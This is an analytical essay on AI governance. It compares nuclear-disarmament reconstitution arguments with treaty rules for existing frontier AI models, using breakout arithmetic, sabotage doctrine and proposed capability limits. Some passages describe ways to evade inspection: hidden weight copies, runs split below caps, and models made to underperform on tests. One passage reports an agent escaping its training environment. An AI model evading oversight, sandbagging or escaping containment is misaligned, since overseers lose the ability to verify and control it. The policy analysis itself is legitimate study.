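Nuclear strategists have argued since 1946 about whether the ability to rebuild a weapon can substitute for having one. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan to put dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. Because the authority could not have stopped a government from seizing plants on its own territory, the planners wanted to spread the plants among the major powers. If one government seized its plants, the others could seize theirs, and none would gain an advantage.

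Jonathan Schell, a writer who campaigned for disarmament, developed this idea in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Countries would destroy their warheads but keep regulated preparations for making new ones. A country that broke the ban would soon face rebuilt arsenals on the other side, so "factory would deter factory". In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell wrote that if Russia broke a ban, other countries could stop it only by rearming. But he did not want the reserves to stay as they were forever, and he called for further steps "below zero".

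Michael Mazarr proposed a faster version in 1997, which he called virtual nuclear arsenals. Countries would take their weapons apart and store the pieces, but could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. Acton (2016) noted in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* that such schemes appeal to the same belief in self-help that people usually cite against disarmament.

Schell's and Mazarr's arguments share the premises that the parties can rebuild at similar speeds and would discover a violation quickly. Two other shared premises are that the violator couldn't destroy the others' factories while they rebuild, and that a few weeks as the only nuclear power wouldn't be enough to win.

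The economist Thomas Schelling doubted the premises about safe factories and short leads. In 1976, two years after India set off a nuclear device, he argued that people who said India "had" the bomb meant that it could build one if it decided to. Switzerland, he wrote, had no real army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He expected disarmed nuclear powers to keep the same kind of potential. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) argued that a responsible government would hide some bomb material, since enough plutonium for a weapon fits in a kitchen freezer, and would assume that others had done the same. When war looked likely, everyone would race to rearm. The winner could bomb its rivals' factories, or threaten to bomb them unless its inspectors were let in. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. The only hopeful alternative he saw was an emergency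 agreement for both sides to rebuild small arsenals under the inspections already in place.

Schelling's conclusion depends on the first few bombs being very valuable. A December 2009 reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said he relied too much on the idea that a few weapons could rule the world, because he misread how the Second World War ended. Mazarr had answered the fear of a race differently, saying it was highly unlikely that countries would plan to launch weapons as fast as they reassembled them. Ford found little basis for that confidence, because the winner of a race would have strong reasons to strike unless the loser's factories were invulnerable.

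Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, objected that only finished weapons deter anyone. An aggressor could seize a city such as Hamburg before its victim had rebuilt a single bomb, then rely on the victim's reluctance to start a nuclear war over the city. Waltz also expected countries to compete over how fast they could rearm.

No group of nuclear powers has ever disarmed, so nobody has tested either side's argument. Ford concluded that reserves could at least help countries reduce their arsenals, even if they can't make it safe to reach zero. Parties that relied on reserves would need to agree when anyone could use them. In a 2012 Brookings paper, Michael O'Hanlon wanted any treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to include clear rules on how major powers could rearm after a violation.

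### A two-party model

The disagreement is easier to pin down with some arithmetic. One party cheats by secretly starting to rebuild a forbidden capability, and the other party starts when it notices. The cheater's head start is:

head start = detection time + other party's rebuilding time − cheater's rebuilding time

The cheater benefits only if its head start is longer than the *decisive time*, which is how long it must be the only party with the capability in order to gain an advantage that the other party can't undo.

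Suppose retraining a deleted model takes ten weeks and restarting a stored one takes almost no time. Suppose also that inspectors notice retraining after two weeks and fairly heavy use of a stored model after four. They might never notice a single running copy.

| What the two parties have | Detection time | Cheater's head start |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the model | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Both delete it | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
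| Only the cheater keeps it | 4 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Only the other party keeps it | 2 weeks | None: the other party is ready 8 weeks earlier |

When the two parties have equal reserves, the rebuilding times cancel out and the head start equals the detection time. It is still slightly better for both parties to delete their reserves than for both to keep them, because retraining is easier to notice. Deletion also leaves time to act, since inspectors would find the cheater eight weeks before it finished retraining.

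But deletion on both sides is hard to verify, and if one party secretly keeps a copy, its head start grows to 14 weeks. The best argument for allowing reserves is that a legal reserve on the other side would cut that lead by ten weeks, however long detection takes.

It holds only for some values of the decisive time. If the decisive time is eight weeks, reserves on both sides make cheating pointless, while keeping a hidden copy would be worthwhile against a party that had honestly deleted its own. If it is three weeks, a four-week head start is enough, so reserves give both parties a reason to move first, and each knows that the other has one. Honest deletion would still be safe. If it is one week, neither reserves nor deletion works without faster detection. If it is 20 weeks, cheating isn't worthwhile in any row of the table.

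Schell's and Mazarr's arguments therefore depend on the decisive time being longer than the detection time, whereas Schelling assumes it is shorter. In his scenario, the winner uses its first weapons against the loser's factories, so the loser never finishes rebuilding and the decisive time is only as long as it takes to attack. A model good enough at hacking to disable a rival's data centres could have a similar effect.

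Parties that store equally capable models may still have unequal reserves. If each copy needs 16 chips, a party with two million chips can run 125,000 copies, while one with 200,000 chips can run 12,500. To balance reserves, an agreement would have to limit the chips available to run the models, as well as the models themselves.

### When the capability improves itself

A forbidden AI model differs from a bomb in that its owner can use it to build a better one. Suppose both parties have the same stored model, but the cheater starts two weeks earlier. Measure capability with some number C, which starts at 1 and first doubles after eight weeks. After t weeks of use, there are three simple possibilities:

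- Improvement gets harder, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last: C = 1 + t/8
- Every doubling takes eight weeks: C = 2^(t/8)
- The model speeds up research so much that each doubling takes half as long as the last: C = 16/(16 − t)

The table shows how many times as capable the cheater's model is as the other party's.

| Weeks since the cheater started | Slowing | Steady | Accelerating |
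|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 14 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 3 |
| 15.5 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 5 |

The cheater has a two-week head start in all three cases. If progress is steady, the cheater keeps a 19% advantage, and if progress slows, the other party gradually catches up. If progress keeps accelerating, the cheater is five times as capable as the other party within four months. The formula for accelerating progress gives infinite capability in week 16, so real progress would have to slow before then as chips and experiments ran short, though perhaps too late to help the other party.

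Requiring equal reserves would not help, since the reserves in the example are already equal. The parties would need to detect a violation within days, or stop the cheater before the acceleration began.

### Would a short lead decide anything?

Leads of several months have not been decisive so far. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney noted that China was only about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and that capabilities advanced at a manageable pace. They also expect nuclear powers to be able to protect enough of their missiles to retaliate, even against a country with far better AI. The model's decisive time may therefore be very long.

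Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that past leads are a poor guide to fully automated AI research, which could turn a small gap into an enormous one. They write that most projections put superintelligence months to years after full automation. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days to weeks. A rival with a stored model could probably respond if it had many months, but if it had only days, it might still be debating the evidence when the contest ended.

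METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. This is evidence of acceleration, but a single doubling doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue. A government deciding whether to keep models in reserve or delete them would therefore not know the future rate of improvement, which matters most to that decision.

Governments could try to lengthen the decisive time. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that states race because they expect whoever reaches human-level AI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making a country resilient enough to ride out a period when a rival is ahead. Better protected networks and nuclear forces would make a short lead less valuable, and would be useful even without an agreement.

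### Theft, and who gains from a freeze

In the model, only the party that built a reserve can use it, but a dormant AI model can be stolen. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A thief that already had enough chips would cut its rebuilding time from ten weeks to a few hours. Because the theft would leave the original in place, the owner might still believe it had a 14-week advantage.

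Theft could make the balance between two parties more stable by making their reserves equal. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending deterrence by sabotage, even counted stealing weights as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. But the thief might not be the rival government, and the stolen copy would be outside any system of inspection, so the possible gain in stability is a poor reason to leave a model badly guarded.

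Real parties would also start from different positions. Suppose the leader has a model that the laggard would need 26 weeks to match. If the leader keeps it in storage and then cheats, its head start is 4 + 26 − 0, or 30 weeks. If the leader deletes it but keeps its methods and chips, retraining takes ten weeks and the head start is 2 + 26 − 10, or 18 weeks. Deletion therefore shortens the head start by 12 weeks but leaves most of it. In either case, the laggard would gain nothing by cheating, because the leader could finish first.

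A freeze that lets everyone keep their models would suit the leader, at least at first. The laggard would gain if it could study published methods, hire people or buy chips while the leader stood still. This is Friedman's central criticism of the AI Futures Project's Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argued that by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the plan offers Beijing what Washington would refuse to give. If the plan preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections can't solve this problem, because one side would find the terms unacceptable from the start.

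A party's own forecast would matter too. The leading party might be glad to freeze its lead if it expected to lose it within a year, but it would have little reason to stop if it expected automated research to make the lead permanent.

### Threats of sabotage

A party could also try to prevent a breakout by threatening to attack the AI project behind it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a state that bids for AI dominance to face preventive sabotage from its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

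Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable companies. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM doesn't depend on the victim being able to retaliate after a first strike, because the attack itself disables the dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack, with a large fleet of AIs fully automating AI research as the clearest case. They also want inspections, and think the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept them.

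In the two-party model, an attack adds a delay to the cheater's rebuilding time. A ten-week training run that inspectors notice after two weeks is a good target because it depends on a large site and has eight weeks to go. A stored model is a poor target because it is already running by the time anyone notices it, and the owner may have copies elsewhere. Destroying a data centre could still stop the owner from running a hundred thousand copies of the model, but it would not stop them from running a single copy.

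Critics doubt that rivals would know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals may not see each other's progress well enough to deter it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* stresses that the approach requires some level of progress that rivals can monitor and interrupt before it is too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful, because states could deliberately get better at monitoring and sabotaging each other's projects.

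Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact limits. The United States has not said precisely which cyberattack would lead to a nuclear response, and they think this uncertainty helps restrain its rivals. Uncertainty works less well for AI research, which companies do every day, than it may for an attack on a power grid, which is plainly hostile.

The threat may also be too weak to deter a state or too dangerous to carry out. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. But an attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response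 to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American AI dominance than a nuclear response.

If projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. Friedman thinks making data centres deliberately vulnerable, as Plan A proposes, could likewise tempt governments to strike first during a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Those attacks destroyed enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to say where the enriched uranium was.

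In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who once proposed keeping nuclear weapons disassembled, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. A threat to bomb data centres would also make dormant models harder to control. Any owner who took it seriously would want to hide spare copies of the weights in several places, and an inspector could not tell those copies from preparations to cheat.

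## What could an agreement say about models that already exist?

An agreement could leave existing models with their owners, only require owners to declare them, or order the models locked away or destroyed. Most published proposals limit new training and barely address finished models. Deleting or locking up a model increases the time its owner needs to run it again from hours to weeks. Any longer delay requires taking chips away too.

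To compare the rules, suppose party A has trained the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but has not released it. The agreement's limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twelfth of what A used. Party B has no model above the limit and would need 26 weeks to build one as good as A's. Each party has 50,000 H100-equivalents.

| Rule | What happens to A's model | Time for A to run it if the agreement fails | What inspectors must check |
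|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze training only | A keeps it and may use it | None | That nobody trains above the limit |
| Destroy everything above the limit | A deletes every copy | 10 weeks | That no copy survives |
| Destroy in verified stages | A deletes the last copy at the final stage | Hours, then 10 weeks | Each stage, then that no copy survives |
| Let the limit rise | A keeps it switched off until the limit reaches it | Hours | That A isn't using it |
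| Joint custody | A hands over an encrypted copy and deletes the rest | 10 weeks, or hours if B returns its share of the key | That no other copy exists |
| Declare and warn | A keeps it, may use it, and tells B about it | None | That the declaration is complete |

These times assume that A has no secret copy. With one, it could be running the model within hours under any of the rules.

### Freezing training

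The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most complete text for a freeze. Under it, developers could train models with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

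Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in declared buildings if the chips are in one place, work together, or have links between machines totaling more than 25 gigabits per second. Governments would have 120 days to move these groups and register every chip. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

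Scher and colleagues say a run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 H100s. That assumes the chips run at their full rated speed. At the 40% used in earlier calculations, it would take 18 days.

The draft classifies any further training of a model that predates the treaty as "post-training" and caps it at 10²³ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the compute originally used to train A's model, but later stages of training need so little compute that it could still matter. A's 50,000 chips could reach the cap in 83 minutes. The definitions leave unclear whether several short runs on the same model count together. If they are counted separately, A could keep training the model indefinitely by splitting the work into runs below the cap.

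A could keep the model itself, since MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles mentions no duty to delete such a model. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many had openly published weights, so the draft's notes conclude that governments could not stop people from using them but could stop large modifications. That is a good reason to let people keep using open models, but it doesn't apply to A's model, which nobody outside A has.

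The draft does restrict how A could use the model. Article VIII limits research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, so A could not lawfully use the model to find better training methods. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing this, because a single copy could do such work overnight. Article I also bans deploying superintelligence, but the draft defines the term as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model can be trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP without meeting that definition.

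Scher and colleagues accept that their draft might leave breakout times too short, but they discuss this only in terms of chips. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and it relies on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter a breakout. A stored model weakens that approach, because A could start using it before anyone had time to respond.

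A would probably like a freeze, since it would keep both its model and its lead. It would mainly object to Chinese or American inspectors approving its medium-sized training runs. B has much better reasons to refuse, because it could not lawfully build a matching model, while A could go on using the one it has. B might sign anyway if it expected A's lead to grow even faster without an agreement.

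### Destroying everything above a line

States have agreed before to destroy weapons above a new limit. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed the warships each country would scrap, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each.

Naming each item avoids arguments about whether the rule covers it. The breakout proposal of September 2026 took this approach to AI, listing GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1 for destruction. But B may not know that A's model exists, whereas battleships were hard to hide. A list of names would therefore need a general rule to cover undeclared models, probably based on the size of the training run. The rule would also have to cover altered copies and smaller models trained on the forbidden model's answers. Otherwise, A could keep much of the capability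 in a model below the limit.

After deletion, A would need ten weeks to retrain the model. If B wanted retraining to take a year, A would have to cut its 50,000 chips to about 9,500, assuming training methods did not improve in the meantime. A would then give up four-fifths of its computing power as well as the model.

A would also be the only party destroying anything. In 1922 and 1991, every major party gave up weapons of the same kind, so each government could tell its public what it had received in return. B has no model to delete, but it could offer money, inspection rights or cuts to its own chips.

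B might refuse for a different reason. If it gave something up in exchange for the deletion and A had hidden a copy, B would still be 26 weeks behind.

### Destroying in stages

The chemical weapons timetable began with 1% of each stockpile, but A has only one model, and it keeps the whole capability until the last copy is gone. The stages would have to consist of other steps:

1. A registers the model's fingerprint and lists every copy.
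2. A deletes all copies except one, which it moves to a monitored site.
3. B puts an agreed number of chips into sealed storage.
4. A deletes the last copy, along with late checkpoints and saved answers, while inspectors watch.
5. Inspectors certify the result, and the parties dispose of B's stored chips as agreed.

B should make its concession first, in a form it can reverse, because A can't undo a real deletion. If A stops at step 3, B can take its chips back.

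The whole sequence could take just weeks, which is an advantage because A could restart the model at any moment before step 4. A longer schedule would give the parties more time to build trust, but would also give A more time to use the model or make another copy.

A might still refuse because its loss is permanent. B might refuse because certification at step 5 can't rule out a hidden drive. Stages would show whether A cooperates with inspectors and keeps good records, which mattered a lot in South Africa, but they would not make the final check more certain.

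### A limit that rises

A rising limit would let A keep its model unused until everyone could have one like it. If the limit started at 10²⁵ FLOP and doubled every year, it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about three years and seven months.

B could catch up sooner if training methods improved. If they became three times more efficient every year, B could lawfully train an equally capable model after about 17 months, using 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A FLOP limit would then allow much faster progress than the schedule suggests. Negotiators could correct for this by raising the limit more slowly, restricting research on methods, or measuring capability directly.

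The most detailed plan of this kind is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an American and Chinese agreement. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, and the agreement delays it until 2040. Capability keeps rising during the 2030s, but at a pace the two governments control. Most of the permitted progress comes from adding chips, while the governments hold back new training methods. Inspectors watch the large data centres, and companies must publish their research.

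Plan A also puts new chips where the other country could disable them. If either government took over its data centres for a forbidden project, its rival could destroy much of the computing power the project depended on. This protection would grow as the stock of chips grew. If the number of chips doubled every year, seven-eighths would be new after three years, and country A would have only its original 50,000 chips that country B could not disable.

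That would make it hard for A to run its old model on a huge scale or train a much stronger one, but it would not stop A from running one copy on 16 older chips or retraining the old model in ten weeks on the 50,000 chips. The group's forecasters think the agreement could well collapse before 2040, so what A had in storage could easily matter.

Some supporters of a slowdown would reverse Plan A's priorities by tightly restricting the supply of chips and letting research on methods continue more slowly. One of them thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But improving methods would shorten the time needed to retrain A's model each year and loosen any limit counted in FLOP. Plan A has a related weakness because it makes research public. If somebody published a method that needed only a few ordinary chips, inspecting data centres or threatening to destroy them would not help much.

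A would object to a rising limit because its model would sit idle for years and be out of date by the time it was legal. B would welcome that, but would object to the early years, when A could restart its model in hours and B would have nothing comparable. Raising the limit quickly at first would shorten that period, but it would also give both parties earlier access to capabilities that the agreement was meant to delay.

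### Joint custody

Under joint custody, A would encrypt the model, give B a share of the key, and delete its other copies. A could not run the model without B, so if the agreement collapsed, A would have to retrain the model, just as if it had deleted the weights.

The hardest term to negotiate might be what happens to B's share when the agreement ends. If B must destroy it, A loses the model permanently and has little reason to prefer custody to deletion. If B must return it, A can restart the model within hours, so B loses the protection of custody just when it needs it most.

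A neutral third party could also hold a share and release it to A ten weeks after either side left the agreement. A would then get the model back no sooner than if it had deleted and retrained it, but it would save the cost of retraining. B would have the same ten weeks to prepare.

A might reject this for fear of theft, since B would already hold one share of the key. B might reject it because A could have kept an unencrypted copy. Custody works best for a party that wants to keep its model for reasons other than rivalry, such as safety research or a promise not to delete it.

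### Declaring, warning and conditional pauses

The least demanding rule would let A keep and use its model as long as A told B about it. MIRI's suggested path to a full treaty includes a version of this before any binding limits. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, periodically tell each other about the capabilities and hardware of "high-consequence AI systems" in their jurisdictions, and give notice of major training runs.

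Whether A would have to declare an unreleased model depends on how the parties define "high-consequence". The definition should cover models in storage. The parties could also require notice before an owner restarts one, perhaps the same 14 days that the draft treaty requires before anyone moves chips. Inspectors could check compliance when a model is used heavily in monitored data centres, but they would probably miss a single copy.

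A would worry that B could use a declaration to see how far ahead A is and what to steal. B would learn that it is behind but get no means of catching up, and might respond by racing. Still, a declaration would give later inspectors a baseline, and an agreement that began with limits instead could not apply them to undeclared models.

The conditional treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 would add the power to stop development later. Developers that exceed a threshold of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

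If development pauses only when auditors see a reason, governments don't need to agree today on how dangerous AI is. But a duty that applies to *developing* a model would miss A's, which is already finished, so the treaty would need to require audits from anyone who holds a model above the threshold. Even then, a pause in development would leave A with its weights and a breakout time of hours. The pause might also come when A was furthest ahead, which would be the worst time for B to stop. A's institute and B's would have strong reasons to disagree about whether the risks had become unacceptable.

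### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to what they build. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes human control as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Their main principle, quoted in Downes's (2026) commentary of the same name, is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." The other principle would require a developer to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

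According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI had already halted training and testing of its strongest models once, in September, when an agent broke out of its training environment. They said the company lost ground to competitors because of the halt.

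They favour perplexity as the measure, an idea set out eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

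log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models reach scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and on a concrete milestone to meet before passing it, such as a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage.

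Davidmanheim objects that different companies' scores aren't comparable. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with log probabilities that add up to −1,400. A model that splits the passage into 2,000 tokens scores 0.70, while one that splits it into 2,800 scores 0.50 and looks much more advanced. Developers could solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

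Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using this one as a limit. The details are in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

His main objection is that the score covers only the first stage of training and misses later gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score for predicting text, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on prediction would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

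Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the score gets worse but the model stays just as capable. If a limit covered only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

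OpenAI's figures support the main objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they were almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. He still finds the measure useful, and scores have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative about current models than about those of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test text.

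It's unclear how such a limit would apply to A's model, which is already past it. The question is a practical one, since OpenAI's chart, as Mowshowitz notes, includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. The proposal refers to progress *beyond* a threshold, which describes a planned model better than a finished one. Constantin reports that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

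Developers could set the first limit above every existing model. A would then keep everything it has, and B would have room to catch up. This would be the easiest version to agree on, but it would do nothing about dormant models. Developers could instead forbid A from using its model until it met the safeguard milestone. A would have a strong reason to keep the weights, since the model could become legal at any time, and B would have to trust that A had left it switched off.

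Measuring A's model would also be difficult. The test takes little compute, since sixteen H100s could process a million tokens in about five minutes. But reinforcement learning changes how a model predicts ordinary text, so inspectors would need the checkpoint from the end of the first stage. A may have deleted that checkpoint or could offer a weaker one. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measures suit an existing model better because inspectors can apply them to the finished version. But they would have to run the model, and A could try to make it perform badly.

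Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the text so far, which lets companies decide when they have earned the next step. But it is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that changes over time can still restrain developers between changes.

### Leaving the agreement

Every rule above also depends on what a party may keep when it leaves the agreement. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member that wants to leave must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. The treaty doesn't require the departing member to give up the nuclear plants or material it acquired as a member.

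North Korea showed how little the notice period could mean. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal that June, one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, less than two weeks after expelling the IAEA's inspectors, it declared that it was leaving and that only one day of notice remained. The other members never agreed on whether its exit was valid, but North Korea kept its reactor and thousands of used fuel rods, from which it extracted plutonium. The IAEA's board reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, a few days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

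A three-month notice period would be slightly longer than the ten weeks A needs to retrain its model. If A honoured the limits until the notice expired, B would have 13 weeks of warning before retraining began. If A still had the weights, it could run the model on the day the notice ended, or secretly on the day it gave notice.

Article XV of the draft treaty is much stricter. According to MIRI's summary, a state must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and during that time the other parties may take steps to ensure that it doesn't keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. The withdrawing state must cooperate. For A, those steps would presumably include deleting the model and removing most of the chips. The other parties would have to remove about 40,500 of A's 50,000 chips to leave it a year away from rebuilding the model.

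A government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to hand over four-fifths of its computing power to rivals it fears. The draft provides for disputes, sanctions and, in an extreme case, narrowly targeted cyber or military action. Those threats could work against a small country that imports its chips, because the other parties could also cut off its supply. They would be much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

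The two countries would also run the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose them as the first members of its Executive Council, which would need consensus for any new action and let each member veto the technical staff's decisions. A member that was leaving could therefore block the measures meant to disarm it, unless it lost its vote during the notice year.

The parties could strengthen the clause by carrying out part of it in advance. If A had already deleted its model, or if a neutral country held a share of the key, A would have less to take with it. If many of A's chips were in other countries or within B's reach, B could remove them without A's cooperation. A clause like Article XV could probably be enforced against a major power only for chips and keys that were outside that power's control before it gave notice.
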